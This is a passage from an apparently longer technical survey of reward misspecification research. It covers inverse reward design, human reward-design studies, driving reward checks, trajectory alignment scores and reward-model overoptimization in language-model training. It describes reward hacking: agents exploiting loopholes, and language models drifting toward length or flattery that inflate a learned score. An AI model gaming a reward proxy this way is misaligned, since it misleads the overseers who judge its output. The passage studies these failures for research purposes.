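In the simplest version, the robot has a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. The proxy puts an arbitrary weight on the lava indicator. Any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the lava weight remains uncertain in the posterior.

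A second version, offered as a model of the boat race, uses two sensors whose readings agree until the agent meets lava, which looks like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. A reward that relies on the first sensor explains the designer's choice as well as one that relies on the second. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Lava then scores −0.2 if the reward relies on the first sensor and 1 if it relies on the second, while the real target scores 1 either way. The planner assumes the worst case, so it heads for the real target.

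Both versions are rather artificial, since a designer who has forgotten lava wouldn't build a lava indicator. In the other two versions, the robot gets only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer gives the target a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and never considers lava. In one, the proxy is a linear formula fitted to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of safe terrain. In the other, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns a value to the label.

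The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. Inverse reward design made this share considerably lower than following the proxy reward literally did. With inverse reward design, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had terrain indicators, and it did about as well with the linear formula on raw numbers.

The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier has to give every lava cell a label, and on a map with several lava cells there is a good chance that it labels at least one as the target. The inference is also harder because it uses a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain the designer's choice, and a classifier's labels aren't a weighted sum of those numbers. This weakness matters because Alice's reward in the original lava story also depended on a classifier, so the remedy worked least well in the version closest to that story.

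The measure also favors cautious robots. It counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Another limitation is that none of the rewards came from real designers. The experimenters drew the proxies at random in the two versions with terrain indicators and fixed the values themselves in the other two. Lavaland is good evidence that the calculation works as intended when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about whether real designers fit those assumptions.

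### What the caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which avoids unfamiliar things will avoid good ones too, such as a giant pot of gold. In the worked example, suppose the unfamiliar cell is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Crossing it now scores +4 on average, compared with −8 for going round, but the robot still takes the detour because the worst case for crossing is −14. A household robot that encountered a new object every few minutes would spend much of its day avoiding them.

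The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. The rewards in the experiments were weighted sums of features. If the only features were the terrain's red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express "avoid lava, prefer dirt to grass", and the posterior would spread its probability over candidates that are all wrong.

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider a robot with two conflicting rewards, perhaps because Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. Including the true reward among the candidates matters more when the environment changes, because rewards that agree in the kitchen where the robot learned to cook may disagree in another, as in the door-sill example.

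In their small cooking gridworld, one reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. Making dough for cake or toast uses up the flour needed for pasta. If one of the two rewards is right, the robot should make dough. But if each reward has its own mistake and Alice wants neither cake nor toast, the robot should leave the flour alone until it knows more. Only the methods that allowed for such mixtures of the two rewards kept the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that every method faces a tradeoff between protecting against mistakes and being useful, the same tradeoff as in the pot of gold problem.

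The model of the designer is also simple. It treats errors as random, and as more likely when they do little harm on the training map. A designer who always undervalues comfort, or a whole profession that forgets the same hazard, would violate this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left biased designers and experiments with people for later work.

### Asking the designer again

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key. But it is hard to know what to ask about, since the designer didn't think of lava either.

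*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single act of writing a reward with a series of small choices. In its example, Alice is designing the reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, then stops, having forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The assistant later books a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design can't correct this mistake, because all it learns from Alice's reward is that the $7 flight was the best available.

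So the program offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she prefers the $8 one, which reveals how she feels about overnight flights. The program chooses its questions by *information gain*, meaning how much the answer is expected to narrow down what the true reward could be.

The researchers tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid where the robot should approach some objects and avoid others. In each case they trained in one environment and measured regret in 100 new ones. Asking small questions worked worse than ordinary inverse reward design at first, but better after as few as five questions. Carefully chosen questions worked better than random ones.

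When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program modeled it as a plain weighted sum, the program's uncertainty became small while its regret stayed high. A robot with so little uncertainty would have no reason to be cautious or to ask further questions.

The answers came from a simulated Alice whose error rate was exactly what the program assumed, which is about as favourable as a test can be. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that the method can't learn the weight of a feature, such as lava, that is missing from the training environment. It helps with features that were present in training but never affected the best choice.

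Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, but a change that fixes the reward in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment instead. They treated each reward as evidence about a common true reward and multiplied the evidence together. They tested this with 30 online participants on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

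On average, participants needed 51.4 percent less time than with the usual method, and the results had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. In the grid study, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards written in the usual way. That also lowered regret, though writing one reward per environment was still better. This comparison separates the benefit of the inference from the benefit of an easier task, using rewards that people actually wrote.

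In a follow-up with five terrain types, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of them, and it roughly vanished with two or all five. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The new grid maps rearranged familiar terrain, and this study had no lava either.

The follow-up work also found that maps on which few rewards produce the right path led to lower regret. Finding a reward that works on such a map tends to take longer, but that reward is more likely to be close to the true one. A designer with limited time might therefore benefit from looking for these maps.

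### Choosing the next test environment

In He and Dragan's *assisted reward design*, the designer writes a reward for the environments considered so far, and a program treats that reward as evidence of the goal, as in inverse reward design. The program then searches the development pool for the environment that would provide the most information about the goal, and the designer revises the reward to take that environment into account.

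The program scores a candidate environment M by its information gain:

gain(M) = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's reward for M

It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one candidate reward is certain and grows as the probability spreads across the candidates. In the lava example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A map without lava has a gain of zero. So does a map with lava in a far corner, since the robot would take the same path whatever the reward for lava. A map where the robot must either cross the lava or go round it has a gain of up to 0.47 bits, because the two candidates lead to different behaviour and the designer has to choose between them.

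The method tends to find failures without searching for them, because the current reward may well be wrong in an environment where plausible rewards favor different behavior.

To make each proposal, the program plans a drive for each of 500 candidate rewards in each of 64 randomly selected environments, or 32,000 drives in total. This took four minutes in a simple simulator, and He and Dragan say it would be intractable to run a full reinforcement learning algorithm in place of each plan.

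Their simulated car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. They compared choosing environments by information gain with choosing them at random and with choosing the most "difficult" ones, where the cars and cones are closest. A simulated designer went through nine rounds with each method, and the researchers measured regret in 500 deployment environments. Information gain led to lower regret than both alternatives, whether the designer wrote a separate reward for each new environment or one reward for all of them.

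Many engineers would try the difficulty rule first. It failed because it kept proposing similar crowded scenes, whose problems the designer had already dealt with in earlier rounds.

They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each method, producing 36 designs. This study had no known true reward, so the researchers counted violations of their seven checks for bad driving. Rewards designed with information gain caused the fewest violations on average in deployment environments. The experts also judged the car's behaviour to be worse in the environments that information gain proposed than in the "difficult" ones, which is desirable because a test should expose a reward's flaws.

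Some of the most highly rated proposals broke none of the violation rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. A team that searched for collisions, as He and Dragan say is common in industry, would have overlooked these. The study was small, though, with 14 colleagues and one merging task.

The bigger limitation, given in a footnote, is that the method works best when the development pool is vast and includes every situation the robot will meet in deployment. If deployment is drastically different, the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways. The experiment is close to the favourable case, because its deployment environments have the same cars and cones as the development pool. The other cars start within a narrower range around the robot's own, which makes close encounters more common but doesn't introduce a new kind of situation. The study shows that a designer can find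 rare failures faster when they are somewhere in the pool, which is valuable when the pool has about 274,000 environments. But searching the pool can't reveal failures caused by something missing from it, such as lava when none of the maps contain any.

### When the new thing appears in use

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) continues the questions after release. The robot stores the new environments it encounters, and when it has enough for a batch, the program asks about them and updates the posterior. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously. Each new batch of gridworlds contained features missing from earlier batches, to imitate a changing world. The robot reached the best possible behaviour after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start.

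Until then, while the posterior was still wide, caution tended to keep the robot near its starting point, and it earned much less reward than a robot that planned for the average. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", and adds that a large enough penalty on uncertainty could make a robot choose an action that is certain to do harm over a useful one with an uncertain reward. The simulated designer in these tests also answered using the true reward, whereas a real designer would have to judge several rewards in every environment of the batch.

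Similar planning works when the posterior comes from demonstrations instead of a written reward. In a gridworld with one unfamiliar tile, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives crossing the tile an average value of 8.0 and going around it 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the robot goes around. This gridworld is only an illustration, almost identical to the lava example, but the same method trained on the Atari game Space Invaders in about seven hours. Inferring a range of rewards therefore no longer requires a world as small as Lavaland.

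All these robots either avoid an unfamiliar object or wait for somebody to explain it. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to guess what the object means for the task. It also starts from demonstrations, such as a person showing a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush. The robot learns a reward from these, and that reward then stays fixed. The language model compares the demonstrations with other movements in the same scene and describes the likely intent, for example "pack art supplies". When modelling clay turns up later, the model judges whether it serves that intent. If it does, the robot scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush. If not, the robot treats the clay as a distractor.

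This deals directly with the pot of gold problem, because the clay is unfamiliar but the robot should seek it. The alternatives that Amin and colleagues tested make understandable mistakes. Matching by name groups a paintbrush with a toothbrush, and matching by appearance groups it with a broomstick.

The experiments tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. Each method was scored on how often its reward ranked the movement a person would prefer above an alternative. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 percent on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7 percent on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. One rival method used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the gain doesn't come from the language model alone. On a real robot arm, GIFT's reward was higher for packing the clay and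 for storing a phone as a valuable. GIFT used GPT-4o, which is old by now, and a current language model would probably infer intent better.

The robot received object names as text, so the tests did not cover recognition errors. GIFT also cannot yet abstain when a match is uncertain. It must match every new object to a training object or label it a distractor. If nothing in the demonstrations was dangerous, a language model that correctly classified lava as unrelated to art supplies would label the lava a distractor, and the reward would give the robot no reason to avoid it.

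## Studies of people designing rewards by trial and error

Most of those experiments used simulated designers, who made random mistakes. Real designers also make systematic ones, partly because they revise their rewards by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward this way. Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and seven had closed a loophole after seeing the agent exploit it.

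Such revisions can build details of the test into the reward. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describe an agent that should reach a goal square as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives works wherever the goal is. A faulty alternative gives 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, and the designer marks the good moves square by square. On the original grid, both rewards lead to the same routes, so the designer can't tell them apart by watching the agent. But if someone moves the goal, the second reward still sends the agent to the old square.

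### 5,196 rewards for one task

Booth and colleagues studied a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten. Over 200 steps, the true reward is 1 for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. The proxy reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

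The researchers built proxies from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped those that obviously favour drinking for ever, which left 5,196. For each proxy, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then changed one of the algorithm's settings and trained ten more. They ranked the proxies under each setting by the true reward their agents collected during training, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of proxy pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

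They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 proxies, which experts had written by hand.

| What changed | Proxies compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

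Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a pair of proxies ranks in the same order under both settings 53.5 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. With one proxy, new agents averaged about 94,000 points of true reward at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99, across 1,000 agents per setting.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since averages of ten runs are unreliable and noise pushes tau towards zero. In the first ten runs, one proxy averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues picked that proxy because its gap was so large. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was still large but smaller than the first estimate.

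The experiment also measures something milder than reward hacking. It adds up true reward over all of training, so a proxy that makes an agent learn slowly counts as a failure. An agent that never learned to eat may well have scored badly on the proxy too. The results are good evidence that learner shift can ruin a tuned reward, but they don't show agents scoring well on the proxy while doing the wrong thing.

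One proxy held up best when the discount factor changed. It gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and 0.5 when it isn't, regardless of thirst. It was the best proxy at a discount factor of 0.99, and at 0.8 and 0.5 it did at least as well as the proxies that had won there. This proxy is the true reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, subtracting a constant can't change which policy is best, so the proxy has the same best policy as the true reward. But another proxy clearly beat it at the higher learning rate, so even a correct reward can suit one learner better than another.

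### What thirty experts did

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents got a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

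Participants could have typed in the true reward, and all the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97 percent of participants added hints anyway. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each of the 30 experts' final rewards and checked whether it earned as much true reward as it should. On a small grid with food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners.

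The program placed food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent. Four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents, the minimum, had about a 30 percent chance (2/3 cubed) of never seeing such a placement. For those people, the failure was environment shift. Unlike the 14 robotics experts in He and Dragan's study, these participants had no program to propose revealing environments.

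Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 designers, or 68 percent, overfitted their rewards to their learners. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a designer as overfitting if some rejected reward beat the chosen one by 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

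This is a lenient test. Training lasted a million steps, so 20,000 points is a difference of four steps without hunger per episode, and a designer who tried several rewards had several chances to be counted as overfitting. On a stricter measure, which averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 designers overfitted. Both measures leave out the designer's own algorithm and settings. Overfitting means that the chosen reward was better with the learner used for tuning and worse with others, but the study checked only whether it was worse with others, so some of these designers may just have chosen badly.

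### Scoring steps instead of adding them up

Participants talked aloud as they worked, and 83 percent described ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, but only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

One person designing a reward for the four-by-four grid gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

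A rough calculation shows why. In the worst layout, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent at the food eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10 points. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and loses 9. Drinking and walking back takes ten steps at 0.3 each, which adds 3. The whole round earns 4 points in 29 steps, or 0.14 a step. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on most steps and −1 on perhaps one step in eleven, which averages 0.18. (The calculation ignores the risk of getting thirsty again on the way back, which makes the trip even less attractive.)

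If food and water are three steps apart, the agent earns 10 − 3 + 1.2 = 8.2 points in a 17-step round, or 0.48 per step, and it goes to eat. A designer who happened to test this short layout would have seen the agent eating and had no reason to change the reward.

### Where the comparison with a classifier stops

Booth and colleagues adapt their definition of overfitting from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Suppose an engineer builds 50 image classifiers and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on test images. Part of that classifier's lead is luck, so it will probably do worse on new images. In reward design, the classifiers correspond to the candidate rewards, and the test images correspond to the algorithms, settings and environments the designer tries.

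If researchers tune a reward with algorithm A and then use it to compare A with algorithm B, the comparison is unfair because A has an advantage unrelated to how well it learns.

But the engineer can fix the problem by drawing fresh images from the same source. A reward designer usually has no such source, because nobody draws learning algorithms at random. Booth and colleagues suspect that people tend to retry the same algorithm with new settings, which would mean their tests aren't independent. Training on a reward can also cause behaviour shift, whereas a classifier doesn't change the images in its test set.

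Luck is also a smaller part of the problem, because someone who picks the best of four rewards has few chances to be fooled by a lucky run. The drinking reward fails for a systematic reason, and a thousand more runs with the food close to the water wouldn't reveal the failure. Test images also come with correct labels, while most reward designers don't have an exact true reward, as Hungry Thirsty does, to score their agents with.

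### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no exact true reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight "sanity checks". A reward can fail some of these outright, while others only give a warning.

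| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain hints about how to drive? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Do the designers separate the hints from the true reward? | In none of the 8 closely examined papers with hints |
| Does the reward rank staying parked above crashing halfway? | No in 7 of 9 that allow the calculation |
| Does it demand safer driving than a drunk teenager's? | No in all 9 |
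| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Does the paper describe the problem in full? | In 1 of 10 |

The hints included staying near the centre of the lane and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A designer can check whether a reward ranks crashing above staying parked without training an agent. For the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, Knox and colleagues estimate about 1,003 points for completing a one-kilometre trip, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. The crash scores higher than staying parked because the reward gives points mainly for distance travelled.

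Two rewards got this order right, and for those Knox and colleagues asked how much risk the reward accepts. One comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. With a crossing time of four seconds and a limit of 20 seconds, the totals are:

- crossing safely: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
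- crashing halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- staying put until time runs out: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the probability of crossing safely at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying put. Then

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward favours driving even if one attempt in seven ends in a crash. At the point of indifference there are about 5.06 safe crossings for each crash, and the crash itself comes after half a crossing. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is 5.56 × 20 metres, or one collision every 110 metres.

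The other reward allows a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that even this is 2,000 times the crash rate per kilometre of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover all kinds of road and intersections are dangerous. Also, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But no reasonable adjustment would make a crash every 110 metres acceptable.

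For a collision penalty of C, the same equation gives (C − 0.9)/1.8 safe crossings per crash. Requiring 1,000 kilometres, or 50,000 crossings, between collisions would take a penalty of about 90,000 points instead of 10.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. An agent that has just started training crashes often, and with a huge penalty it may learn that not moving is safest. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty from a low value to its proper one as the agent improves.

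They found no blatant loopholes like the boat's in these papers, perhaps because trial and error had removed them. That fits the totals for CARLA, where a completed trip is worth twice as much as a crash. If the car can always arrive safely in the simulator, a good learner learns to do that, and the designer never finds out how the reward ranks crashing against parking. That ranking starts to matter when a safe arrival is unlikely, for example on ice, where a sensible driver would stay at home.

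### Scoring a reward before training

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is one stretch of behaviour from start to finish. A person says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs, and the program checks which one has the higher return under the proposed reward. Let A be the number of pairs on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree. The coefficient is Kendall's tau again:

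(A − D) / √((A + D + X) × (A + D + Y))

X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. Without ties, this is (A − D) divided by the number of pairs.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the safe drive and a 10 percent chance of the crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above parking, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

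The coefficient can be computed without a true reward, and rescaling the proxy doesn't change it. Adding potential-based bonuses to an endless task doesn't change it either, provided both trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's true metric, so it contained no human error. The researchers also chose pairs of rewards likely to mislead people, such as rewards that scored single steps.

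Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Their participants were eleven practitioners, whereas Booth's were mostly students. They set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, and couldn't train agents while they worked. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's choice in each pair and the returns under their current weights. Six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

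The difference is large but comes from very few people. In a group of five, a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 is possible only if one person's reward worked practically every time and the other four people's rewards practically never did. One more person with a working reward would have doubled the group's average. The coefficient didn't save much work, since people revised their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

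Revising eight weights 44 times against the same 15 pairs is also tuning on test data. The 2026 paper later describes training reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. This may produce better rewards, but the pairs used for training can't also serve as an independent check.

### Automated design in Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient in a system that designs rewards for a realistic racing game. The only instruction was a sentence about winning races within the rules and with good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds:

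1. A language model writes ten reward functions.
2. The system calculates each one's coefficient from the preferences collected so far and keeps the best five.
3. It trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs and chooses the best.
5. A person comments on that agent, and the language model uses the comments in the next round.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players using a reward its designers refined over a long time. When a language model replaced the person's comments, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are old by now, so a current system might need less help.

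The coefficient probably contributed little to this success. Each round produced ten preferences, one for each pair of its five agents, so the system had none to use in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. Ma and colleagues later pooled 400 preferences and found that the coefficient needed about 100 before it predicted clearly better than chance which rewards would train the better agents. In Hungry Thirsty, by contrast, 12 ranked trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but that game is played on a four-by-four grid, and a designer can't assume that so few would be enough for a racing game.

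The system also tested its rewards with short training runs and then trained the final agents five times as long. Knox and colleagues had warned about this form of learner shift, but here the longer training did not push any agent over the limits. Both stages used the same car and track, so the experiment did not test environment shift.

### Trajectories missing from the list

A coefficient describes only the trajectories used to calculate it. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if these all come from one region of states and actions, the coefficient can miss misalignment elsewhere. They recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

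In the example of the robot vacuum cleaner with the dust reward, twelve recordings of people cleaning make 66 pairs, and the coefficient is a perfect 1 if the reward ranks them all correctly. If a thirteenth recording shows a robot tipping out its bin and collecting the dust again, the person ranks it last and the reward ranks it first, which adds 12 disagreements. The coefficient falls only to (66 − 12)/78, or 0.69, which a designer might well accept. It counts every pair equally, but an agent trained on this reward will learn to produce the trajectory that the reward gets most wrong. Accuracy tests of the reward models used for language models have a similar weakness.

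Ma and colleagues found a case of this in Gran Turismo. They took the rewards from two poor runs and adjusted the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with a successful reward over recorded races. They then trained new agents on the adjusted rewards. One of these rewards improved its agent's finishing position but also led to more collisions than the successful reward did. The recordings came from the agents of a single training run, and a high correlation over them didn't guarantee that new agents would drive like those trained on the successful reward. This is only one case, but the environment stayed the same and the correlation was nearly perfect.

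More recordings from the same source may not help, but a designer can also write down trajectories without recording them. Knox and colleagues could compare crashing with staying parked using only the reward formula and an estimate of the trip's length, with no recording of a crash. A designer can therefore check behaviours that don't appear in the development set, as long as somebody thinks of them.

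## Experiments on learned reward models for language models

The reward models used in RLHF are neural networks. Unlike the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, they have no short formula for a designer to check by hand, so developers depend heavily on tests.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data are comparisons. A person or another model looks at two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model r to make this loss small on average:

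loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points less. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the comparisons don't measure how good an answer is on its own.

Developers test a reward model on a development set of comparisons kept out of training, checking how often it scores the chosen answer higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton created 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth. Their reward models hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

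As the language model trains against the reward model, behaviour shift sets in, and its answers stop resembling those in the comparisons. In a survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation leads to kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's data. There, surface features such as length or flattery can dominate the score. (Flattery was the fault that made OpenAI withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.)

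A reward model can be less accurate in use than in testing even before a language model is optimised against it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained a reward model on answers from a public dataset. It chose correctly in 76 percent of pairs from that dataset, but in only 59 percent of pairs written by the language model they were about to train, where guessing would get 50 percent. A developer who tested only on the public dataset would have missed this drop in accuracy.

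### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how far a language model can optimise a reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and used them as proxies.

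They optimised each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models. The gold score, relative to where it started, followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

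α and β are fitted constants, with different values for each method. Roughly, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors eat up the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Best-of-n is hard to overdo in practice because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly with n. If quality peaked at n = 1,000, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

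Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and led to higher peak gold scores. A larger language model started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, where larger agents found a new way to cheat. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, so a sudden change at some larger size remains possible.

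Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues later got a small improvement over the original model with their χ² penalty.

The experiment doesn't show how human raters make mistakes. The gold model is a neural network like the proxies, and its judgment is correct by definition. Real raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a language model could learn to exploit that even if the reward model predicted their choices perfectly.

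Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for true quality. A correction for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent quality from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

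### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows like

√(min(log M, K))

The log M part comes from the limited number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every compared answer couldn't choose one above this limit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

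The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by the KL divergence K, should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, so that experiment barely distinguishes them. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Under both formulas, the returns to increasing M diminish very quickly.

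In the theory, the gain levels off and never falls, because the proxy in the proof gives each answer the best estimate the data allow. A higher expected proxy score therefore always means a higher expected true score. Real reward models make worse errors. The tests also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave training a language model to later work.

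### Training a new agent on an old reward

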